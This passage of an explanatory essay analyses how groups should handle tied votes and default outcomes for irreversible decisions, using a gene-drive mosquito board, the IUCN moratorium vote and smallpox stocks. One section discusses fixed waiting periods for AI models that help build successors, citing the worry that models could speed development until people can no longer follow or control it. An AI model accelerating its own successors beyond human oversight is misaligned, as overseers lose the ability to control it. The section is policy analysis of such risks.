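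The double test exposes people who want today's number of mosquitoes for its own sake, but when a step is irreversible, it doesn't refute people who worry about effects nobody has yet observed. Removing a drive might require releasing a second one, so a member could refuse because removal is dangerous rather than because fewer mosquitoes are better. Members therefore have to imagine that removal is cheap and safe. Even then, they would have watched the drive in the wild for years by the time the rain stopped. A member could consistently reject an untested drive today, accept it in an emergency and keep it after years without serious harm.

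### Reasons that can survive the test

*Transition costs* are a legitimate reason to keep the present state even if another would be somewhat better. However, they are usually paid once, while the benefits may continue. If a release programme costs 30 to set up and saves 10 a year, it pays for itself in three years, and a member who objects only to the cost should support it if the savings are likely to last longer. The cost of going back also matters. The board can put a price on abandoning a reform that would cost another 30 to undo, but not on abandoning a release that nobody can undo.

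*Settled expectations* count because people make plans around existing rules. A farmer may have built an organic business on a legal promise that neighbours would not grow modified crops, and it would be unfair to withdraw that promise on a tied vote. The argument is much weaker in the mosquito case, since few people's plans depend on malaria persisting. It can also favour the applicants. If they had been legally entitled to a licence after a successful trial, and had spent years on the trial, refusing the licence after a tie would upset their expectations.

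*Long experience* of the present state is the most important of the three for a new technology. Suppose a region has a hundred years of records, and its mosquitoes have not caused an ecological collapse in that time. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* years, its annual chance is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is 3% here. An unreleased gene drive has no record in the wild, so the same calculation gives no upper limit on its risk.

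A limit of 3% a year is not very reassuring, since at that rate the chance of at least one collapse in fifty years would be 78%. A century of records rules out frequent disasters but not rare ones. The limit also applies only while conditions stay similar, and a warmer climate or wider insecticide resistance would make the old records less useful. The clearest finding in those records is that people die of malaria every year. Experience makes the present state more predictable, which has some value to a cautious board, but it doesn't show that the present state is good.

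### A majority can reject what would benefit it

A group can also keep the status quo when most members would gain from change and none of them is biased. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991) explained how in *Resistance to Reform*. In their example, a reform would give 51 of 100 voters $5 each and cost the other 49 voters $1 each, for a net gain of $206. If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would pass 51–49.

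Now suppose that 49 voters know they will gain, while the other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of the 51 expects to get

(2 × $5 − 49 × $1)/51 = −$0.76

They all vote against, and the reform fails 49–51, although everyone knows that a majority would have benefited.

With slightly different numbers, the same mechanism produces a tie. Suppose each of the mosquito board's eight members represents a district, and release would benefit five districts by 2 each and harm three by 1 each. Four members know that their districts will gain. The other four know that one of their districts will gain and three will lose, but not which, so each expects an average loss of a quarter. The vote is 4–4. If refusal is the default, the region gives up a net gain of 7, even though the members agree completely about the effects of release.

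Compensation could break this deadlock. The winning districts gain 10 in total and the losers lose 3, so the winners could promise to make up any loss and still come out ahead. The four uncertain members would then have no reason to vote no. But they would have to trust the promise, because the winners would no longer need their votes once the insects had been released.

Fernandez and Rodrik also point out that voters can repeal a reform if it turns out to hurt most of them, but if they reject one that would have helped most of them, they never find out who would have gained and so have no reason to reconsider. This is an argument for trying more reforms when they are reversible. It doesn't apply to a gene drive, because a majority that regretted the release could not undo it.

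### Choosing the default by wording the question

In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) voted on whether its members should hold back from releasing genetically engineered wild species. IUCN has more than 1,500 members, including governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. The French pollinator charity POLLINIS and seven co-sponsors proposed the measure, Motion 133.

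In the memorandum published with IUCN's *A moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, the sponsors appealed to the precautionary principle. This is roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify failing to guard against it. They argued that case-by-case review was not enough, because risk assessment has large gaps and nobody can retrieve the organisms after release. According to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*, Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society objected that a blanket pause would rule out tools that could protect both people and wildlife.

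The day before voting on the moratorium, IUCN members adopted a general policy on synthetic biology, with 88% in favour according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025). IUCN (2025) described the policy as a framework for case-by-case decisions that neither supports nor opposes the technology. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 IUCN World Conservation Congress* (2025) reports that on 15 October members approved five amendments to Motion 133, the moratorium proposal, and then narrowly rejected the amended motion.

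The text in IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* contains five bracketed passages, which appear to be the five amendments. They soften the motion in these ways:

- The title changes from a "moratorium" to a "precautionary deferment".
- One new passage recognises the possible benefits of genetic engineering for conservation, health and adaptation to climate change.
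- Another links conservation to poverty, food security and health.
- A statement that engineering wild species is incompatible with conservation values becomes an acknowledgement that members disagree about this.
- A passage that excludes releases from research gains a time limit, "until robust risk assessment frameworks are developed".

The main request has no brackets. It asks members not to consider products that involve modified wild organisms able to reproduce and spread, such as those carrying gene drives, or products that spread loose genetic material in the environment to switch genes off. Both limits would have lasted "until the IUCN World Conservation Congress formally votes to decide otherwise". Research in contained laboratories could have continued.

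IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists the motion as not approved. In GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), the campaign group Beyond GM puts the margin at one vote. Truthdig gives the same figure. Revive & Restore, which opposed the moratorium, agrees that the result was narrow.

A one-vote margin is hard to interpret because IUCN counts votes in two chambers, one for governments and public bodies and one for non-governmental organisations. A motion needs a majority in each (Comité français de l'UICN, *Congrès mondial de l'Union internationale pour la conservation de la nature*, 2025). Neither Beyond GM nor Truthdig says which chamber the motion fell short in. If "one vote" means one short of a majority, that chamber may have tied.

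When a motion must pass two chambers, both it and its opposite can fail. Suppose the public bodies vote 51–50 against a moratorium on releases and the non-governmental organisations vote 300–250 in favour. The moratorium fails in the first chamber. If they had voted on whether to permit releases instead, with the same views, the motion would have passed the first chamber 51–50 but failed in the second 250–300. Releases would be left to case-by-case judgment if the moratorium failed, but would not have permission if the second motion failed. An exact tie in a single chamber has the same effect. If both chambers had majorities against the moratorium, however, a motion to permit releases could have passed, and the wording would have mattered less.

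The motion would also have set the default for later votes. If it had passed, its opponents would have needed a majority to lift the pause at the next IUCN congress, due in 2029. Because it failed, its supporters will need a majority to impose one, and a tie will leave case-by-case judgment in place.

Each side could also claim to be defending the status quo. Supporters could present Motion 133 as an extension of the moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms that IUCN had adopted in 2004, while opponents could present it as a new ban that undercut the policy members had adopted the day before. The result bound no government, and anyone planning a release still has to follow national law, which may have a different default.

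A body can limit the effect of a motion's wording by setting its default before anyone drafts the motion. The mosquito board's rules could require five votes in favour of any release, however the question is put. If a motion to forbid a release failed, the release would still need those five votes.

### Who benefits from a bad default?

Naming the default in advance also affects a proposer's power. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978) imagined an official who wants as much public spending as possible and makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters can choose only between the offer and the default, so the worse they find the default, the more spending they will accept to avoid it.

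Suppose the board is deciding how many remote islands may host trials of a gene drive, and a director who wants as many as possible writes the only proposal. The proposal needs five votes, so the director must win over the fifth keenest member. That member would like six islands and objects equally to numbers the same distance above or below six.

| Islands if the board deadlocks | Islands the director can get |
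|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 |

The fifth member's ideal is six islands. With a default of none, this member will accept eleven, because that is only five too many, while none is six too few. With a default of three, the member will accept at most eight. A default of no trials therefore looks the most cautious but leads to more trials than any other default in the table. When the default is ten, the director would do best to propose nothing. If members could amend the proposal, they could cut it to six and remove most of the director's advantage.

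Members who like the default have an advantage, because they can get what they want without winning a majority. Four members who want no trials can block every proposal by voting together, and if the default is zero trials, they lose nothing by refusing to compromise. If the default were three trials, they might agree to two. Under consensus rules, even one member who profits from a harmful status quo can preserve it by refusing to agree. A tied vote is also weaker evidence of danger, because some members who voted against a proposal may have been willing to accept a smaller trial but had no need to offer one.

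## When is waiting better than deciding?

If the mosquito board refuses a licence, the applicants can reapply next year with better evidence, but nobody can recall the insects once they are released. This gives even members who don't favour the status quo a reason to wait, and economists have worked out how much waiting is worth.

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until the group knows more. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wild land that a planner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. The planner doesn't yet know how much people will value the land in its wild state, and can't restore it after development. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more should develop less at first than one who simply compares average costs and benefits. Claude Henry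 reached much the same conclusion that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. It holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk, because leaving the land wild this year keeps both choices available next year.

The OECD points out that this value requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A deadlocked group may well not have that opportunity.

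### What a year's wait is worth to the board

Take the board's earlier stakes, a gain of 1 from a safe release and a loss of 20 from a dangerous one, with a 1% chance of danger. Releasing now is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79

Suppose waiting a year reduces any later gain or loss by a tenth, because it would start a year later. If a study settles the question during that year, the board will release the drive only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89. If the board learns nothing during the year, it will release the drive anyway, a year late, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.79, or 0.71.

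*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that economists call "option value." The environmental version, usually called quasi-option value, is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. For the board, that is 0.89 − 0.71, or 0.18. The version from investment theory is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 0.89 − 0.79, or 0.10. A board choosing between release and delay needs the second figure, because the first leaves out the losses from delay.

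Waiting stops being better than immediate release once the delay reduces the gain by about 20%, even if the study is perfect. If delay reduces the gain by a tenth each year, a perfect study that takes two years is worth 0.80, slightly more than immediate release, and one that takes three years is worth only 0.72.

Few studies are perfect. Suppose that a study never raises a false alarm but catches only half of dangerous drives.

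| Chance of danger | Release now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait, catch half of dangerous drives | Wait, learn everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10% | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The zeros in the second row mean that the board ends up refusing. At a 10% chance of danger, a clean result from the weaker study raises the odds of safety from 9:1 to 18:1, short of the 20:1 the board needs. The board would refuse whatever the study showed, so waiting for it has no value. Waiting would have some value if a study caught more than 55% of dangerous drives, because a clean result would then make release worthwhile.

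A tie postpones the release but doesn't start a study. If funding research also takes five votes, a board that splits 4–4 on everything can wait for years and learn nothing. At a 1% chance of danger, that leaves it with 0.71 instead of 0.89. The board could avoid this with a rule that automatically orders and funds a study after a tie.

The study must also be strong enough to change votes. In the earlier example, every board member put the danger at 3%, but four would release at odds of safety of 20 to 1 and four insisted on 100 to 1. If the study catches half of dangerous drives, a clean result raises the odds of safety from 32 to 1 to 65 to 1, and the vote is still 4–4. A clean result would meet the stricter four's threshold only if the study catches at least 68% of dangerous drives. Enough evidence can therefore break a deadlock over values, but the board should work out how much it needs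 before agreeing to a year's delay.

### When learning is a reason to act sooner

A group that expects to learn more should sometimes be more cautious now and sometimes less, as Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Let *x* be the size of the first step and *V* the best result the group can still achieve afterwards, given *x* and what it then believes. The answer depends on how much a slightly larger *x* adds to *V*, and how that amount varies with the group's later beliefs. If that amount is a concave function of those beliefs, the prospect of better information favours a smaller first step, and if it is convex, a larger one. If it is neither, there is no general answer.

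The board can run into this if it has a remedy. Suppose that the chance of danger is 5%, and that a treatment costing 1 would cut the loss from a dangerous drive from 20 to 5, although the drive would stay in the wild. Without further learning, release is worth −0.05 if the board never uses the treatment and −0.30 if it always does, so it should refuse. Now suppose that the board will find out next year whether the drive is dangerous. It could release today and pay for the treatment only if necessary, which is worth

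0.95 − 0.05 × (5 + 1) = 0.65

If a year's delay would reduce the gain by 40%, waiting for the answer is worth only 0.57. The board's best choice then changes from refusal to immediate release because it can expect to learn more. This depends on the treatment working, so a board that hears about a treatment from the applicants should want to see it tested first.

Caution can also require spending that can't be recovered. Refusing the drive might mean building a factory for sterile male mosquitoes, and that money would be lost if the drive turned out to be safe. In *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), Charles Kolstad compared irreversible pollution with irreversible spending for pollutants that build up over time, such as greenhouse gases. Lasting pollution is a reason to cut emissions early, but only if people might later want to reduce the accumulated stock faster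 than they can. Because money invested in pollution controls can't be recovered, there is also a reason to spend less until more evidence arrives. Either effect can be larger. Renting equipment for a year could keep both choices open for the mosquito board.

Delay may also cause irreversible losses. Suppose the release is meant to save a rare bird from a mosquito-borne disease, and the bird might die out during the year. With a 1% chance of danger, even a perfect study isn't worth waiting for if there is more than about an 11% chance that the whole gain will be lost in the meantime. Deaths from malaria while the board waits are permanent losses too, so the board has to include them in the amount it deducts for delay.

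The calculation changes again when a group can take a partial step. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when a planner can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing. A seabed regulator could license one small site and leave the rest alone, but a group deciding whether to release a gene drive has no such partial option.

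### Can anyone learn without using the technology?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the case for waiting to a technology that spreads gradually through an economy. Its main example is generative AI. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might be disastrous. If it is, the disaster strikes at a random time, and some sectors that have switched can't switch back.

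Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so a planner should let the least dangerous sectors adopt a new technology first and the others as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. Under their formula, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and about 3% after 40. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

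If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This is partly because damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology can do more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so losing a few early years matters less. But when the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

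In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date while the other sectors choose freely.

They also assume that the evidence arrives at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. In defence, they argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but accept that early use might help people learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, bases his reply on that possibility. He calls their assumption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only if people use the technology, and sooner the more they use it.

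The difference matters most when people can stop. Suppose the applicants offer the board another mosquito, whose modification dies out within a year unless they release more. Each year of use brings a gain of 1 if the mosquito is safe and a loss of 20 if it is dangerous. For a single year, the board should approve it only if the chance of danger is below 4.8%. But if the board can learn from a year's use whether the mosquito is dangerous, it can approve a second year only if the first went well. With an 8% chance of danger and the second year's value discounted by a tenth, the first year is worth −0.68 and the second 0.83, for a total of 0.15. The board would be accepting an expected loss in the first year to find out whether the mosquito is safe, and the break-even chance of danger rises to 8.7%.

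Gans's first-period results depend on whether the planner can reverse adoption and whether the planner would adopt the technology with no prospect of learning. He calls a planner who would adopt it "optimistic" and one who wouldn't "pessimistic."

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt more now | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
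| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less; pessimists do not change |

The surprising entry is the one in which the pessimist adopts more of an irreversible technology. This makes sense only if limited use does little harm and still reveals something about the risk. A test mine on the seabed might qualify, because the damage would be permanent but could be confined to one patch. A self-spreading gene drive does not, because it would have caused its full harm by the time the board had learned from the release.

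Theory can't settle this because the two sides disagree about where evidence comes from. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the process in the laboratory resembles the one outside, as with many drugs and building materials. Such tests are less useful when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. Predators and rival species could also respond to a gene drive in ways that no cage trial would reveal. Supporters of delay should therefore be able to name the test that will produce the missing evidence, and supporters of early use should explain how the group would stop if the results were bad.

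### Voters who end a trial too early

Even when a reversible trial is the best way to learn, a group may vote to end it too soon. Bruno Strulovici explained why in *Learning While Voting* (2010). Voters discover at different times whether a reform suits them. Those who are still unsure worry that the winners will become a majority and lock in a reform that hurts everyone else, so they vote to stop while they still can. Fernandez and Rodrik describe a related mechanism, but in Strulovici's, good news for a minority can lead the other voters to end the trial.

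Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019) reduced the problem to a committee of three in *Collective Experimentation*. The members vote on whether to start a risky project, receive some news, vote on whether to continue, receive more news and then vote on whether to adopt it. The project pays 500 tokens to each member it suits and 50 to each member it doesn't. At the start, each member has an even chance of being suited. The safe alternative pays everyone 350. In each round of news, a member the project suits has a one-half chance of learning that it does. Members it doesn't suit receive no news.

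Suppose that one member learns in the first round that the project suits her. Each of the other two now has only a one-third chance of gaining. If the trial continues, one of three things can happen to an uninformed member:

- He gets good news himself, with probability 1/6, and will receive 500.
- Only his uninformed colleague gets good news, with probability 5/36. The two winners then outvote him, and his expected payoff is 140.
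- Neither of them gets good news, with probability 25/36. The committee drops the project and he receives 350.

Continuing is worth about 346 to each uninformed member, slightly less than the 350 from stopping. Both therefore vote to stop, although continuing would raise the committee's expected total from 1,050 to about 1,088.

In theory, removing the middle vote solves the problem, as does requiring unanimity to stop the trial at that stage. Either change makes continuing the default. Freer and colleagues tested the first change with 96 students at George Mason University. Half voted at every stage, and the other half had no middle vote. When exactly one member had received good news, those who voted at every stage should in theory always have stopped, but they did so only 33% of the time.

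The bigger problem came at the final vote, where students often adopted projects they should have rejected. When only one member was a known winner, committees without the middle vote adopted the project 36% of the time, compared with 22% for committees that voted at every stage. Committees without the middle vote also adopted more of the good projects, 94% against 75%, but voting at every stage still gave better results overall. Freer and colleagues found that uninformed students were too optimistic about their chances, and the middle vote stopped some projects before the students could adopt them by mistake.

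The students were dividing small gains and losses among themselves, and none of their mistakes was permanent. When a trial could lead to an irreversible step, wrongly adopting the technology at the end would do far more harm, so the group running it has a stronger reason to keep the option of stopping early. But a board of eight could split evenly on whether to continue, so its rules need a default for ties during the trial as well as in the final vote.

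### The smallpox virus

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, recommended destroying the smallpox virus stocks but made this conditional on a further decision. Destruction has been postponed, and if members fail to agree, the laboratories keep the virus by default.

In 1999 the World Health Assembly let Russia and the United States keep their stocks of smallpox virus until 2002 at the latest, so that researchers could finish work on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. In 2002 it extended the permission without setting an end date. In 2011 members reaffirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed and agreed to discuss a date in 2014, but they couldn't settle on one then. By 2026 the wait had lasted thirty years, counting from the Assembly's 1996 recommendation to destroy the stocks.

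Option value supports at least the early postponements. Destroying the smallpox stocks looked irreversible, and researchers had specific questions to answer with live virus. Their work helped produce two smallpox drugs, tecovirimat and brincidofovir, which US regulators approved in 2018 and 2021. But the value of waiting depends on what researchers still expect to learn, so finished work can't justify another extension.

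Waiting prolongs the risk that smallpox will escape from a laboratory. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, Janet Parker died of the disease. She was a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, where a laboratory was studying the virus. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials, two of which still contained live virus. Nobody knows the annual chance of a serious escape today. If it were one in a thousand, the chance over thirty years would be about 3%. Members considering one more postponement see only the small annual risk, and they have never had to vote on all thirty years at once.

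Destruction may also be less final than it looked in 1996. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, from purchased DNA fragments and published the work in 2018. The smallpox virus's genetic sequence is public, so a skilled laboratory might be able to rebuild it too. Governments would then lose less by destroying the stocks, since they could recreate the virus if they needed it, but they would also gain less, because someone else could recreate it.

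### Timed delays for AI

The smallpox delay has no end date, but a group can also set the length of a delay in advance. AI companies have begun to consider fixed delays for models that help build their successors. The worry is that each model could speed up work on the next until people can no longer follow or control the process.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of these companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes instead that a company that develops a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

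Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. If six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once the process takes off, as he supposes they might, the 14-day waits would total only twelve weeks.

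In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from modelling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

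Whether a few months are enough depends on what people do with them. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and favours a pause while the US seeks an agreement with China. In *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), AdamYedidia recounts how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests learning more from the same wait by starting the 60 days only when the company releases the model to the public. Patel argues that public release is risky, but less so than letting a model build its successor, and that a company unwilling to take the smaller risk shouldn't take the larger one. His proposal is similar to Gans's learning by doing and has the same weakness, because the public release itself could have irreversible effects.

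A timed delay also has a default. If the agency's members split evenly over an extension, the delay ends on schedule and the company may use the model.

Delay has costs here too, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that they are very large. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at launch. Launching raises life expectancy if

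(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. It does so for any *x* below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Those figures compare launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, a delay is often worthwhile, but usually a fairly short one. The longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

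Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Someone who also counted future generations could accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the chance of extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. A group can agree on every estimate of risk and still split over how long to wait, because its members disagree about whose interests to count.

He also models a developer who tests the system repeatedly during the pause. The best plan then has no fixed launch date. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. Under Amodei's proposal, the wait would adjust in this way only if the agency could agree to extend it after bad results.

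## Does the precautionary principle break the tie?

A board can wait a year for evidence and still split 4–4 when it arrives. Many environmental treaties and laws use the *precautionary principle*, often summarised as "better safe than sorry", to guide decisions made under uncertainty. Only some versions of the principle give the board a reason to keep the mosquitoes in the laboratory after a tie.

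### Harm, evidence and response

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that most versions of the precautionary principle specify how bad the possible harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what somebody must then do about it.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible harm must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

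About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) also puts the burden on the proposer and sets the standard of proof at near-certainty, but only for harm that could spread worldwide. Versions like these also drop Rio's limit to cost-effective measures. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that a version without that limit can conflict with ordinary cost–benefit analysis.

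Rio's wording wouldn't settle a 4–4 vote. Under it, supporters can't argue that the board must allow the release because nobody has proved it harmful. They can still argue that the danger is small or that too much would be lost by refusing, and all four can keep voting for release. The wording can even help the applicants. If they want to use the drive to save a rare bird, the bird's extinction is the irreversible damage, and doubt about whether the drive will work is no reason to postpone the release.

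The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks such wording achieves very little. In "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002), he describes a continuum from weak versions that no reasonable person could object to, to strong ones that would require a fundamental rethinking of regulation. But regulators have often treated a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing, as they did for years with asbestos, so a rule against that argument can be useful even if it doesn't break ties.

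A burden of proof does seem to break ties. The applicants have to convince the board, and half of it remains unconvinced, so the release doesn't go ahead. Justice Field reasoned similarly about appeals in *Durant*. But the result depends on what the applicants have to prove. A tie always means refusal if they must win a majority, but it might be enough if they must reach a standard of evidence. With a 1% prior chance of danger, for example, a 4–4 vote leaves the odds of safety at 99 to 1, far above the 20 to 1 that the board's usual stakes require.

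Only the requirement to win a majority creates a *precautionary default*, a rule that withholds permission for a possibly catastrophic step unless the group votes to approve it. The evidence standard is still useful because applicants who must demonstrate safety have a reason to pay for research. They may prefer not to investigate if their product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise. After a tie, the standard could lead applicants to fund the study that a deadlocked board cannot agree to fund, although the board would have to watch how they designed it.

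### Choosing the least bad worst case

Goodin and List say that defaults without a justification are arbitrary, so a precautionary default needs one too. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered one in 2006, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His argument relies on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is far too cautious for everyday use. Suppose one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is better than 5, even if there is a 99% chance that the second will pay 15. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

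- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The group cares relatively little about the gains it would give up by choosing the safest option.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

People who buy insurance reason in this way, since they give up a modest premium to rule out an outcome that they couldn't bear.

The mosquito board could plausibly call its probabilities unreliable, because the gene drive has no record in the wild, but rough estimates may be enough to decide. With a loss of 20 and a gain of 1, release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 4.8%. If the credible estimates run from 10% to 40%, the board should refuse release with or without maximin. If they run from 0.1% to 2%, maximin would reject release even though every credible estimate favors it. Gardiner's argument is most useful when the estimates fall on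 both sides of 4.8%, as they may well do on a board split over the facts.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that such arguments should rest on risk-avoidance rather than on unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are exact. It could describe the board whose members all put the danger at 3% while four of them insist on odds of 100 to 1. But if reasonable people can differ in how much risk they avoid, the four who would accept 20 to 1 haven't made a mistake, and the tie remains.

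The condition about gains is the hardest for this board to meet, because its members can hardly say that they care little about preventing deaths from malaria. The board could meet it if the target mosquito were only a nuisance, or if another method would save nearly as many lives.

Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer a different rule, *minimax regret*, partly because it counts lost benefits. Regret is the gap between what a group got and what it would have got from the best choice in hindsight. Under this rule, the group picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the board's usual stakes, both minimax regret and maximin favour refusal. If a safe release would bring a gain of 30 instead of 1, maximin would still favour refusal, because release could lead to a loss of 20. But minimax regret would favour release, because refusing a safe drive would cause a regret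 of 30, while releasing a dangerous one would cause a regret of 20.

Members may also disagree about which outcomes are unacceptable. Some would name permanent damage to the bats and fish that eat mosquitoes, and others would name another decade of child deaths. If both are unacceptable, refusal no longer guarantees an acceptable result, and Gardiner's argument doesn't apply.

The board can more easily judge whether a threat is realistic, because it can ask for a scientific reason to take the threat seriously without asking for a probability. For example, the gene drive could spread to a related species through interbreeding, which is a known mechanism. Someone who claimed that the drive would infect people would also have to show how that could happen.

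Critics have also questioned the rule itself. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution even in clear cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation do better. Greg Bognar argues that the rule is unnecessary, because a group could treat the unknown outcomes as equally likely and choose the option with the best average outcome. For the board, even odds of gaining 1 and losing 20 give release a value of −9.5, so it would refuse, as maximin recommends. The usual reply is that this assumes knowledge that nobody has.

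The larger difficulty for a tied board is that applying Gardiner's conditions takes judgment. He accepts this for climate change, where he thinks the two sides disagree about whether the conditions hold, not about the principle. The same could happen on the mosquito board. If four members think the conditions hold and four don't, the vote on whether to use maximin will also be 4–4, and the board will need a default for that vote too.

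### Does precaution also forbid refusal?

Sunstein objects to the strong versions mainly because they rule out every option. In *Precautions & nature*, he calls the principle incoherent "in its strongest forms". He means a version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Releasing the mosquitoes carries such a risk, but so does refusing, because malaria will go on killing people and further spraying may harm other insects. The principle therefore forbids both options and cannot break the board's tie.

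Sunstein's objection defeats the version of the principle that he describes, but most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The objection is still a useful check on anyone who invokes precaution against a new technology without counting the harm done by the status quo.

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to repair the principle by requiring *proportionality*. A review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews divides this requirement into two demands. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. *Efficiency* means that cheaper precautions must take priority among those the version can consistently recommend. To build a version, a group chooses a safety target, treats failure to meet it as the harm, and then looks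 for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

Suppose the board defines the harm as many deaths or the loss of several species, and accepts a plausible mechanism as enough evidence. Release meets that test, but so does refusal, because malaria would continue to kill people. The principle then gives inconsistent advice, since it counsels against both. The board could look for another precaution, such as refusing the drive and paying for more bed nets, vaccines and sterile male mosquitoes. If that would prevent most of the deaths, Steel's method works well, because it leads the board to an option that wasn't on the ballot.

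If no such option exists, the board has to demand stronger evidence. If it counts only observed harm, the deaths from malaria count but the feared ecological damage doesn't, so the principle favours release. The board could instead define the harm as the loss of several species, and the principle would then favour refusal. Steel's demands rule out contradictory advice, but the members still have to choose which harm to target, and they may split 4–4 over that choice.

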